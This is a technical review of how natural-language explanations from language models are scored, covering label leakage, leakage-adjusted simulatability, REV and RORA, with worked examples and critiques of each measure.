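The small gain on e-SNLI is partly a ceiling effect, since the predictor was already right 97.67% of the time. Adding the input removed 45% of the remaining errors on e-SNLI, 37% on CoS-E v1.0 and 39% on v1.11. By that measure, e-SNLI explanations leave out about as much as the others do.

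If the pipeline does worse because its predictor doesn't see the original input, supplying that input should help. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, using two newer models of about 8 billion parameters. Their explanations are lists of stock sentences such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The predictor received both the list and the full report, and this pipeline beat the joint model on macro-F1, scoring 0.812 against 0.779 with Llama 3.1 and 0.776 against 0.768 with Qwen3. The researchers attribute the reversal to the predictor having the report.

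Their results give less reason to want the explanations. Llama 3.1 scored 0.811 from the report alone, so the pipeline's explanations barely improved its score, and they raised Qwen3's by only 0.010. Adding sentences copied from the report helped more, raising the scores to 0.829 and 0.831, but with the copied sentences alone the scores were only 0.778 and 0.765. Stock sentences and quotations are less likely than free text to argue for a particular label, so this doesn't directly repeat the earlier comparison.

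### Machine-written explanations score below zero

Wiegreffe and colleagues also scored explanations by how much they help a predictor that has the input:

quality = accuracy of predicting the gold label from x and e − accuracy of predicting it from x

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
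| Pipeline explainer | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

This score resembles simulatability, but the target is the gold label instead of the model's prediction. The researchers made the change because their later experiments add so much noise that the model's output sometimes contains no recognisable label. One of them rated 60 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

Every source of machine-written explanations has a negative score, meaning that the predictor would have done better without them. The joint model's explanations do less harm than the pipeline's, which the researchers take as a sign of higher quality.

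However, the score depends heavily on whether the explainer had the right label. On CoS-E v1.0, the predictor's accuracy was 69.16% from the input alone, so a quality score of −6.21 means it was 62.95% with the joint model's explanations. The joint model's own labels were right 64.84% of the time. On v1.11, the predictor's accuracy with explanations was 55.69% and the joint model's was 55.61%. On e-SNLI, they were 90.09% and 90.81%. In each case the predictor was about as accurate as the joint model, as would happen if it inferred the joint model's label from the explanation and adopted it. The negative scores would then mostly reflect that the joint model labels less accurately than T5 without explanations.

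Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a low score can come from a poor explanation or from a good explanation of a wrong label, and that their score can't distinguish the two.

### An explanation that only repeats the label

A joint model could make the same predictions but always explain them with "the answer is", followed by its label. A predictor that always chose that label would recover the gold label 90.81% of the time on e-SNLI, 64.84% on CoS-E v1.0 and 55.61% on v1.11, all higher than with the real model's explanations. If the predictor also gave that label priority over the input, the quality scores would be −0.14, −4.32 and −6.14, which are better than the real model's on two datasets and almost the same on the third. Neither measure would show that these explanations are worthless.

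The real model may be close to this. The predictor identifies the joint model's own label, whether right or wrong, from its explanation about 99.7% of the time on e-SNLI and 94% on both versions of CoS-E, as estimated with the formula from the first section. Human explanations on CoS-E let the same predictor find the gold label only 84.84% and 68.63% of the time, so the joint model's explanations seem to reveal its label more often than human explanations reveal theirs. The estimate assumes that the predictor can infer a wrong label from its explanation as easily as a right one. It also ignores cases where the model predicts the wrong label but argues for the right one.

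Wiegreffe and colleagues print the joint model's output for four CoS-E questions, and three of the explanations name the label and call it the only possibility. One is "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning." Another is "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." A model can write this kind of sentence about any answer, right or wrong. The fourth explanation doesn't name the label or give a reason for it. Asked what using a computer to talk to a granddaughter might cause, the model answered "stress", because "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter."

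The same measurement can be interpreted in two opposite ways. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat being able to recover the label from the explanation as a sign of quality, because an explanation should depend on what it explains. Hase and colleagues call it leakage, and their leakage-adjusted score holds it fixed. Both interpretations are reasonable, since good and empty explanations can both reveal a label. Later work has mostly moved towards the second. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) object in *REV* that most existing measures capture only the association between explanation and label, and Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) find in *RORA* that such measures are inadequate when explanations leak the label.

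In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) used the bare label to test the measures. No explanation can be more consistent with a predicted label than the label itself, so a measure of consistency should give it the top score, and that score should be the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. They tried a close variant of Wiegreffe and colleagues' quality score, with predictors trained on gold labels but evaluated on how well they matched the model's predictions. Its score for the bare label differed by 20 to 28 points between right and wrong predictions. Chan and colleagues proposed a more stable measure, but concluded that consistency with the label can't establish faithfulness or plausibility, because the bare label gets the highest score but gives very little information about anyone's reasoning.

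### Testing for a link inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues based their case for joint models on more than label recovery. They worried that a large model could learn to predict labels and to imitate human explanations as two unrelated skills, so they designed two tests to detect this.

The noise test adds random numbers to the model's internal representation of each input word. If the label and the explanation come from related processes, they should break down at about the same level of noise. If one holds up when the other fails, they can't be strongly linked. On CoS-E v1.0, both were fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15. Label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality reached its lowest point at 20. The researchers concluded that labels and explanations broke down at similar noise levels on this dataset and the other two.

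For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at a variance of 15. At 20 it wrote that "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 25 it produced mostly quotation marks. One decoder generates both the label and the explanation from the same damaged input, so their joint collapse into gibberish isn't strong evidence of a link between them. The air conditioning question is more informative. At a variance of 20, the label changed from "house" to "movie theatre" and the explanation changed to match ("movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie"), although an explanation that simply copied the label would also have changed.

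The other test asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. For each word, the researchers measured how much a tiny change in its representation xᵢ would alter the model's scores ℓ for the words it generated. They added these effects up separately for the label and the explanation:

importance for the label = Σ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁, over the words k of the label

importance for the explanation = Σ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁, over the words k of the explanation

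They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words with the highest importance for one output, retrained the model on the remaining text, and checked the other output. On all three datasets, hiding the words that mattered for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered for the label also reduced explanation quality more than hiding random words.

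Comparing with random words is a weak test, because "hamburger" and "friends" matter for almost any task involving the question, while a random selection will include words like "a" and "with". The match was also imperfect. In the hamburger example, the choice "have fun" had high importance for the label, while importance for the explanation was spread more evenly over the input. Because the researchers retrained the model each time, the test shows only that the hidden words carry useful information for both tasks, not that the original model used them for both.

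The imaginary model that only repeats its label would also pass. Noise that ruined its labels would ruin its explanations too. Hiding the words that matter for its labels would make both its labels and its explanations worse, which would be enough because the researchers require an effect in only one direction.

### Why passing is not enough

Wiegreffe and colleagues present the tests as a sanity check. A faithful explanation should pass them, but passing doesn't make an explanation faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, suspect that the T5 models passed partly because the similarity thresholds were loose. They object that Wiegreffe and colleagues neither justified their design choices nor tested alternatives. They also argue that tests like these measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's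 outputs agree with each other. Two outputs can agree even if the model produces them through different processes.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, also compares important words, but without the hiding and retraining. It calculates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and gives a continuous score for how well the two match. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made similar comparisons on a much larger scale, with about 428,000 explanations from two Llama models that answered first and explained afterwards. They ranked the input words by importance for the answer and for the explanation, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation.

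Agreement averaged between 0.11 and 0.22 with one measure of importance, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with another. It also varied a lot between explanations of the same answer. For Llama 3.1 on one set of commonsense questions, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Agreement was about the same for right and wrong answers. Training the models to prefer explanations with higher agreement raised it, but the improvement on one measure didn't carry over to the other. This makes it doubtful that either measure captures what the model relied on.

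In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) more directly tested the kind of T5 models that Wiegreffe and colleagues had studied, and found many failures. They searched for insertions that change a model's prediction but go unmentioned in its new explanation, a kind of failure that Cheah and colleagues later measured. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

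For a joint model that explains its predicted label, as WT5 does, the search found such a failure for 31.05% of e-SNLI test items and 48.62% of three-choice CoS-E test items. These rates don't estimate how often the model's explanations are unfaithful in normal use, because the search looks for failures and counts an item if it finds even one. An insertion might also change the prediction indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to other words.

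Atanasova and colleagues ran the same search on three other designs: a joint model whose explanation isn't conditioned on the label, an explain-then-predict pipeline, and a system that writes an explanation for every label. The joint model that explains its predicted label had the lowest failure rate on both datasets. The other three had only slightly higher rates on e-SNLI, from 34.63% to 37.04%, and ranged from 51.06% to 59.04% on CoS-E. Across all their tests and datasets, no design was consistently more faithful than the rest.

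## Leakage-adjusted simulatability: comparing four designs with leakage held fixed

In 2020, Hase and colleagues measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict the model's output. They built a measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which was meant to prevent an explanation from scoring well just by giving the output away. On both of their datasets, explanations written with a label in view scored higher than those written without one. However, LAS only partly corrects for leakage, and some of its scores depend on very few examples.

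### Two choices, four designs

Each design is either serial-task (ST) or multi-task (MT), and its explainer is either reasoning (RE) or rationalizing (RA).

| | Explainer has no label | Explainer has a label |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is an input to the task model | ST-RE, the design of CAGE | ST-RA, new |
| Explanation is an extra training task | MT-RE, new | MT-RA, the design of PredictAndExplain |

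The two older systems used different language models, so a direct comparison would not have separated the effect of the design from that of the model's quality. Hase and colleagues therefore rebuilt all four designs with the 220-million-parameter T5. They used version 1.0 of CoS-E. For e-SNLI, they used a tenth of the training data because one pass through the full set could take more than a day on their hardware.

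In the multi-task designs, one T5 model both predicts labels and generates explanations, and a word at the start of the input selects the task. Training weights the two losses equally. When generating an explanation, MT-RA receives the model's predicted label, while MT-RE receives only the question and choices. MT-RE can predict one answer and explain another because only shared parameters link the two outputs.

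ST-RA writes an explanation for every candidate answer. One question asks what marathon runners who have pushed themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The generator takes the question with each choice in turn and writes an explanation to support it. A second T5 model then takes the question with each explanation and calculates s(aᵢ), the likelihood of answer aᵢ given the explanation for that answer. The probability of an answer is its share of the total:

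p(aᵢ) = s(aᵢ) / Σⱼ s(aⱼ)

Training raises this share for the correct answer. Hase and colleagues needed this new objective, probably because the usual one only raises the likelihood of the correct answer and does not train the model to score the others low. Here the model picked "exhaustion", with the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted".

### Building the score

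The observer, or simulator, is another T5 model that predicts the task model's output ŷ, whether or not that output is correct. An explanation that argues well for the gold label doesn't count as helpful if the task model gave a different answer. Later descriptions sometimes omit this distinction. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) describes LAS as mainly a measure of how much an explanation improves task performance, which would make the gold label the target.

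For each example, the simulator makes three predictions of ŷ, and each counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not:

- a, from the input and the explanation
- b, from the input alone
- k, from the explanation alone

The example's gain is a − b. It is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.

The value of k sorts the examples into two groups. If k = 1, the explanation alone was enough to predict the output, so the example counts as leaking. If k = 0, it counts as non-leaking. LAS is the average gain in each group, averaged again with equal weight:

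LAS₁ = average of (a − b) over the leaking examples

LAS₀ = average of (a − b) over the non-leaking examples

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

The marathon explanation leaks and has a gain of 1. A human explanation for another question scored −1. The question was when people buy more products. The answer was "economic boom", but the worker had written "being able to use", one of the wrong choices.

One simulator makes all three predictions, so its training randomly hides either the input or the explanation. Hase and colleagues found that without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and predicted worse from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. That would have made b too low and nearly any explanation look useful.

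As a made-up example, take 1,000 examples, of which 900 leak. In the leaking group, explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 99%, a gain of 19 points. In the other 100, they lower it from 70% to 60%, a loss of 10 points. Then

LAS = (19 − 10) / 2 = 4.5

while the ordinary gain over all the examples is

(900 × 19 − 100 × 10) / 1,000 = 16.1

The 16.1 figure is the better measure of how much these explanations help overall. LAS is lower because it counts each non-leaking example nine times as much as a leaking one.

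### Four designs and human explanations

Hase and colleagues also scored the human explanations in the datasets, treating the gold label as the human's output. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and the simulator's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation. Results are for the SNLI test set and the CommonsenseQA development set.

| Explanations | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Simulator accuracy, SNLI | Simulator accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
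|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36% | 90.11% |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72% | 81.05% |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97% | 92.31% |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87% | 82.21% |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84% | 88.53% |

The rationalizing designs beat their reasoning counterparts in all four comparisons. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random seeds and got the same result both times, for a total of 12 comparisons out of 12.

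The two reasoning designs do badly for different reasons. MT-RE scores low because its non-leaking explanations tend to mislead the simulator, as one would expect if the model sometimes gives reasons for an answer other than the one it predicted. ST-RE's explanations tend to leak on questions where the output is already easy to guess, so they can do little to improve the simulator's accuracy.

An explainer unsurprisingly does better when it has the output that the simulator must predict. The result also provides little evidence about faithfulness, although Hase and colleagues present LAS as a way to find out whether explanations support the model's actual behavior. LAS uses only the model's inputs, outputs and explanations, so a separate explainer that justified another model's predictions after the fact could score just as well as one whose explanations shaped those predictions.

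Hase and colleagues conclude that ST-RA reaches roughly human-level scores. On SNLI, it scored higher than the human explanations with two of the three seeds and slightly lower with the third. On CommonsenseQA, the human explanations scored higher with every seed, by about 3 to 8 points. They note that similar scores mean only that the explanations affect the simulator's accuracy to a similar degree, not that they are equally good in other ways.

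The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the scores because they account for the choice of test examples but not the randomness of training. MT-RE's score on SNLI was −15.83 with the first seed, but −5.55 and −4.66 with the others. The scores also depend on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues used RoBERTa instead of T5 on SNLI, the score for human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09, and ST-RA's fell from 6.74 to 4.74, with an interval of ±9.68. Sia and colleagues object to any faithfulness measure that depends on an outside model, because the same model with the same explanations could get two different scores.

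BLEU would not have shown these differences between the four designs. On SNLI, it ranged only from 19.41 to 20.94, while LAS ranged over more than 22 points.

### Leakage in human explanations

The same simulator produced the leakage rates for human explanations, about 97% for e-SNLI and 85% for CoS-E. These rates almost match the accuracy of Wiegreffe and colleagues' explanation-only predictors, which is reassuring because the CoS-E simulator was not trained on explanations alone.

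With rates this high, treating leakage as a fault would mean rejecting most of the explanations people write. The marathon explanation leaks because it names exhaustion, but it also connects exhaustion to running too hard, and Hase and colleagues want to measure that connection.

### Checks against people

To test whether T5 could reasonably stand in for a human observer, three of the authors acted as the simulator on 600 examples. Each example got one response based on the input, one on the explanation and one on both, each from a different person. For 468 of the 600 examples, people and T5 agreed on whether the explanation leaked the label. The rank correlation between their results was 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for the gain on individual examples.

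Most of the disagreement about gains came from people scoring 0 where T5 scored 1 or −1. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human simulator. For example, one question was where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. T5 needed the explanation that a "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses", but the human guessed "garage" from the question. People predicted human labels better than T5 did, while T5 was better at predicting the outputs of T5 models, by 12.83 points on average. LAS therefore measures how useful explanations are to a model like T5, which is only loosely related to how useful they are to people.

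In a second check, crowd workers rated explanations for 200 examples from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had no clear relationship with LAS, and leakage was the best predictor. On CommonsenseQA, leaking explanations averaged 2.58 and the others 2.44, and on SNLI the averages were 3.21 and 3.02. These gaps are small, but they appeared even though workers had instructions to give low ratings to explanations that only repeat the answer.

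Hase and colleagues suggest that leakage might explain why models have difficulty learning from human explanations. If an explanation gives away the answer and also contains useful information, a model can rely on the leaked answer and make little use of the information.

### No gain in accuracy

None of the four designs made T5 significantly more accurate at the task itself. Without explanations, T5 scored 88.14% on SNLI and 68.84% on CommonsenseQA. The four designs scored between 87.67% and 88.44% on SNLI and between 66.74% and 69.26% on CommonsenseQA. With the full SNLI training set, the two multi-task designs were within 0.2 points of plain T5.

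Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can explain itself without becoming less accurate. That seems right for T5, but their results with other models are less encouraging. In the version closest to CAGE, GPT-2 wrote the explanations and BERT answered. This pair scored 63.16% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 67.89% for BERT alone, and 85.67% on e-SNLI, compared with 87.01%. Hase and colleagues report no differences here, but drops this large would be unlikely by chance with 950 and 9,824 examples (p ≈ 0.03 and p ≈ 0.006 by the kind of test they used elsewhere). Rajani and colleagues had reported a gain of 8.8 points for CAGE on the same development questions.

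### Training a model not to leak

If LAS measures something worthwhile, one could try to train models to score well on it. LAS itself is unsuitable as a training objective because it isn't differentiable, so Hase and colleagues set up a game between two models. The task model predicts a label and writes an explanation, and the simulator tries to predict that label. The task model's explanations earn a reward when they help the simulator, minus a penalty when the simulator can manage without the input:

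reward = α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

Here p is the probability the simulator assigns to the task model's output. The reward affects only the explanations, so the task model can't increase its reward by switching to answers that are easier to guess.

Hase and colleagues trained the task model either by reinforcement learning with this reward or with a similar objective that uses log probabilities and an approximation that lets gradients pass through the generated text. They call the reinforcement learning unstable. It raised LAS for both reasoning models and lowered it for both rationalizing ones.

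The gradient method reduced leakage in some settings. For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, though this rise could be chance. Only one of the four changes in LAS with this method was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 for MT-RE on SNLI. Even that rise is doubtful, because the same design scored −5.55 and −4.66 with other seeds and no game.

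The penalty may have been too weak. In the reinforcement learning version, α was 0.8. An explanation that states the output outright makes both probabilities 1 and earns a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an explanation reveals nothing by itself, the simulator gives the output a one-in-three chance without the question. To earn more than 0.6, that explanation would have to raise the probability above 83% once the simulator also has the question. Unless the task model can write explanations that good, leaking earns a higher reward. A larger penalty would change this, but Hase and colleagues chose α by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best LAS.

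### Leaking explanations still get credit for leaking

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that it is unclear how averaging over two groups solves the problem of leakage. Their doubt seems justified, because holding leakage fixed would mean comparing explanations that leak equally but differ in content. LAS instead compares the simulator's performance with an explanation to its performance without one, when nothing can leak. In the leaking group, the gain therefore includes whatever the simulator got from reading off the answer. The sentence "the answer is exhaustion" would have earned the same gain of 1 as the real explanation about running too hard.

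The scores for human explanations suggest that the adjustment shrinks the effect of leakage without removing it. Hase and colleagues tuned the simulator to guess about as well from the input alone as a model trained only on inputs. If its input-only accuracy matched that of plain T5, the human explanations on CommonsenseQA raised its accuracy by about 21 points overall. Combined with the leakage rate of 85% and the LAS of 14.73, this implies a gain of about 24 points in the leaking group and 5 in the non-leaking group. Over four fifths of the adjusted score would then still come from explanations that leak. On SNLI, the same calculation gives about 11 points for the leaking group and −2 for the non-leaking group. These are rough estimates.

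Empty explanations can therefore score very well. Jiang and colleagues found that sentences that only state the answer to the five-choice commonsense questions had a LAS of 50.6 points, compared with 36.5 for detailed human explanations. Chen and colleagues also found high scores for sentences that just join the question to its answer. On the photo version of e-SNLI, Sia and colleagues generated explanations from the label alone, so the explanations could contain no information about the picture or the hypothesis. They still scored 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for explanations generated from all the inputs.

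### A few examples carry half the weight

Hase and colleagues weighted the leaking and non-leaking groups equally so that the larger one wouldn't dominate. When nearly all examples leak, this gives the few that don't a large influence on the score. At a leakage rate of 97%, one non-leaking example counts as much as about 32 leaking ones.

In the extreme case of MT-RA on SNLI, the simulator was wrong on only about three of the 9,824 test pairs when given the explanations, so almost every gain was 0 or 1. A confidence interval as wide as ±4.12 then implies that the non-leaking group, which determines half of the score, had at most about 150 pairs.

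If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined, because the non-leaking group is empty and its average would divide by zero. Jiang and colleagues ran into this on a set of yes-or-no questions when they tested explanations that stated the answer. If all but one explanation leaks, the score is half the leaking group's gain, and the one remaining example can raise that by 50 points, lower it by 50 or leave it unchanged. Pruthi and colleagues say the score would be unduly high in this case, but it could also be low. Reporting the size of each group with the score would at least warn readers of these problems.

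### Is a yes-or-no measure too crude?

An explanation can hint at an answer without settling it, but LAS classifies every explanation as either leaking or not leaking. With three choices, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the output correctly a third of the time, and LAS will count those explanations as leaking. If the simulator either reads the answer from an explanation or guesses at random, a measured leakage rate of 85% means that about 78% of explanations really reveal the answer.

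Hase and colleagues anticipated the objection that the leakage groups are crude. They took the probability that the simulator gave to the output, calibrated it to match how often the simulator was right, and used it to sort explanations into anywhere from 2 to 100 levels of leakage. LAS typically changed by less than one point, and the ranking of the designs almost always stayed the same. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't fix the weighting, because every level still counts equally however few examples it contains.

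### Can the adjustment introduce bias?

Leakage is partly a result of what an explanation says. An explanation that makes a strong case for exhaustion will usually reveal that the answer is exhaustion. Holding fixed something that lies on the path from cause to effect hides part of the effect. *DoWhy* (2021), which presents software for causal analysis, gives an example in which this mistake produces an estimate of zero when the true total effect is 10. Hase and colleagues could reply that they want to block this path, since they are interested only in the help that doesn't come from giving the output away.

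That reply doesn't cover a second kind of bias. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that selecting cases by a common effect of two variables can create a misleading association between them. Here, the common effect is whether the simulator guesses the output from the explanation alone, which depends on both the explanation and how well the simulator happens to read it. Sorting by this result puts explanations the simulator misreads into the non-leaking group, and the simulator may well misread them again when it also has the input.

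Suppose that all the explanations are equally good, and that the simulator reads the right output from 90% of them and always follows what it reads. From the input alone, it is right 80% of the time in both groups. The explanations then raise its overall accuracy from 80% to 90%. But in the leaking group its accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, and in the non-leaking group it falls from 80% to 0%, so

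LAS = (20 − 80) / 2 = −30

The explanations helped, but the score indicates serious harm. Real simulators also use the input, so the bias should be smaller in practice. It could still account for part of MT-RE's large negative scores. Dividing leakage into more levels wouldn't remove the bias, because the simulator's own reading of the explanation would still determine the level.

### Keeping the explanation away from the test

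Pruthi and colleagues avoid these problems by never showing the simulator an explanation at test time. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" from examples with explanations, then predicts the teacher's outputs on new examples without them. An explanation that only encodes the old output shouldn't help with the new ones. They tested this on film reviews, using highlighted words as explanations. One trivial method highlighted the first tenth of the review if the teacher labeled it positive and the next tenth if the teacher labeled it negative. A student trained on 1,000 such examples matched the teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations.

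They tested highlights, not free text. A student can also benefit only if its training method makes good use of the explanations. The two approaches can also give different results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared scores from a judge that has the explanation with scores from students that don't. For template-based explanations of which words mattered, the two sets of scores had weak or negative correlations.

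Another design shows the explanation but changes the question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the simulator gets a model's answer and explanation for one input and has to predict the model's answer to a related input, so knowing the first answer is not enough. The explanations helped the simulator for every model in the study.

A simulator's accuracy is harder to interpret when the simulator is a large language model, since it can often do the task without help. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, chose test examples so that the task model got half of them right. A simulator that always gave the gold label would therefore score 50%. Given only a task description and the class names, their simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the task model. Adding explanations changed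 their predictions only slightly.

An earlier version of this test tried to force simulators to use the explanations by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues tried a baseline that explains a prediction of "surgeon" with the single concept "surgeon". This revealed which profession each anonymous label stood for but nothing about how the task model works, and the baseline still scored higher than every real method of its kind. The simulators had explanations only for the practice examples, so withholding explanations at test time isn't always enough to stop leakage. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline like this one in any such comparison.

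## REV and RORA: scoring what an explanation adds beyond the label

LAS can score "the answer is exhaustion" as highly as a real reason. Two later measures, REV and RORA, are meant to prevent this. REV compares each explanation with a sentence that contains the answer but gives no reason, and RORA trains its evaluator to ignore words that give the answer away. Both give bare restatements low scores on commonsense questions, but neither measures faithfulness. REV also fails on yes-or-no questions, and it is unclear how well RORA handles leaks less obvious than "the answer is True".

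### Usable information

Ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited abilities, so an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, even if nobody can decrypt it. Chen and colleagues instead measure *usable information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It counts only the information that a chosen family of models, V, can extract. For example, V could be all the models that fine-tuning T5 can produce.

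The calculation starts from how surprising the right label is to a model that gives it probability p. This is −log p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 0.11 for 90% and 0 for certainty. The entropy of the label Y, given some text B, is the lowest average surprise that any model f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | B) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(y | b)

The usable information that an explanation R adds is the fall in entropy when the model also sees R:

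I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

This measure goes up even when an explanation only makes the model more confident in a correct guess, whereas accuracy-based measures change only if the guess changes.

### REV

For B, Chen and colleagues use a sentence that merely joins the input and the label. One question asks where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, and the baseline sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They fine-tuned two T5 models to output the label. One, g, gets the explanation and the baseline sentence, and the other, g′, gets only the baseline sentence. Then

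REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

An explanation that only repeats the baseline should score zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero.

g′ can be uncertain about an answer that is in its input because it isn't given the question or the choices, so it has to infer which part of the sentence is the answer. An explanation can therefore earn credit by helping to locate the answer, without giving any reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating the question as the explanation scored 0.436 in their tests, while detailed human explanations scored 0.284. Repeating the question probably scores higher because the answer is the part of the baseline sentence that isn't in the question.

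Some of the scores in Chen and colleagues' own examples also look suspicious. "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34 as an explanation of why old pictures are kept in the attic. For a question about where to put a car near your house, the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as much as the human explanation (0.48). The averages across 250 questions are more reassuring, at 0.26 for sentences that contained the answer without explaining it and 1.14 for human explanations.

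When every input has the same set of possible labels, the baseline can give away the right one. For example, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" makes it obvious that the label is entailment. If g′ gives the right label a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation can add only −log 0.95, or about 0.05. Human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues blame the e-SNLI templates, but the baseline also leaves little room for a good explanation to score higher.

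### RORA

Jiang and colleagues measure what an explanation adds to the question alone, after excluding the parts that leak the label:

score = I_V(R without its leaking parts → Y | X)

RORA trains an evaluator to ignore the parts of an explanation that leak the label, because they are hard to cut out of a sentence. One of the paper's questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human explanation is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." Adding "The answer is True." would leak the label.

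1. **Detect the leaking words.** A small classifier learns to predict the label from explanations alone. The researchers estimate how much each word contributes to its predictions, average this over the dataset and flag every word above a threshold. They want a classifier too simple to follow the reasoning, so that it has to rely on shortcuts such as "True".
2. **Edit them.** A T5 model learns to fill in the flagged words from the label, the question and the rest of the explanation. It then fills them in once for every possible label, which might produce one version ending "The answer is True" and another ending "The answer is False". The correct label stays the same in both, so the edited words no longer predict it.
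3. **Train the evaluator.** The evaluator, Φ, learns to predict the correct label from the question and explanation in all versions at once, with this loss:

loss = Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Lₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

Lₑ is the ordinary prediction loss on the version edited for label e, and w scales the evaluator's outputs up or down. An evaluator that relied on the inserted "True" or "False" would be overconfident, so scaling its outputs down would reduce the loss. The gradient would then be large, and the second term would penalize it with strength λ.

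The final score uses the original, unedited explanations and a second model, Θ, which sees only the question:

RORA = average of log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but the gaps can also be clues. In English, a gap before a verb in an unexpected form often means that a negation is missing. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models exploit such patterns.

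### Three explanations of one answer

Suppose the mushroom question has three choices: refrigerator, cupboard and windowsill. Without an explanation, an evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 40% and "cupboard" 50%. Consider three invented explanations:

- **Restatement:** "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
- **Restatement with a reason:** "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator because cold slows spoilage."
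- **Reason only:** "Cold slows spoilage."

Suppose that naming the answer raises its probability from 40% to 99%, and the reason alone raises it to 80%. All three explanations turn a wrong guess into a right one, so a measure based on accuracy, such as LAS, gives each the same gain of 1. Under usable information without any correction, the reason alone scores lowest, at log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69, compared with log(0.99 / 0.4) = 0.91 for the explanations that name the answer.

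For REV, suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 60% from the baseline sentence, and adding the reason raises this to 90%. For RORA, suppose the evaluator has learned to ignore the word "refrigerator".

| Explanation | Uncorrected | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Restatement with a reason | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Reason only | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Both measures should rank the explanations that give a reason as tied for first, REV because its baseline already includes the restatement and RORA because its evaluator gains nothing from it.

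Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on ECQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Explanation | StrategyQA: RORA | REV | LAS | ECQA: RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 |
| Human, plus "the answer is ..." | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 |
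| Question and answer joined | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 |
| "The answer is ..." only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 |

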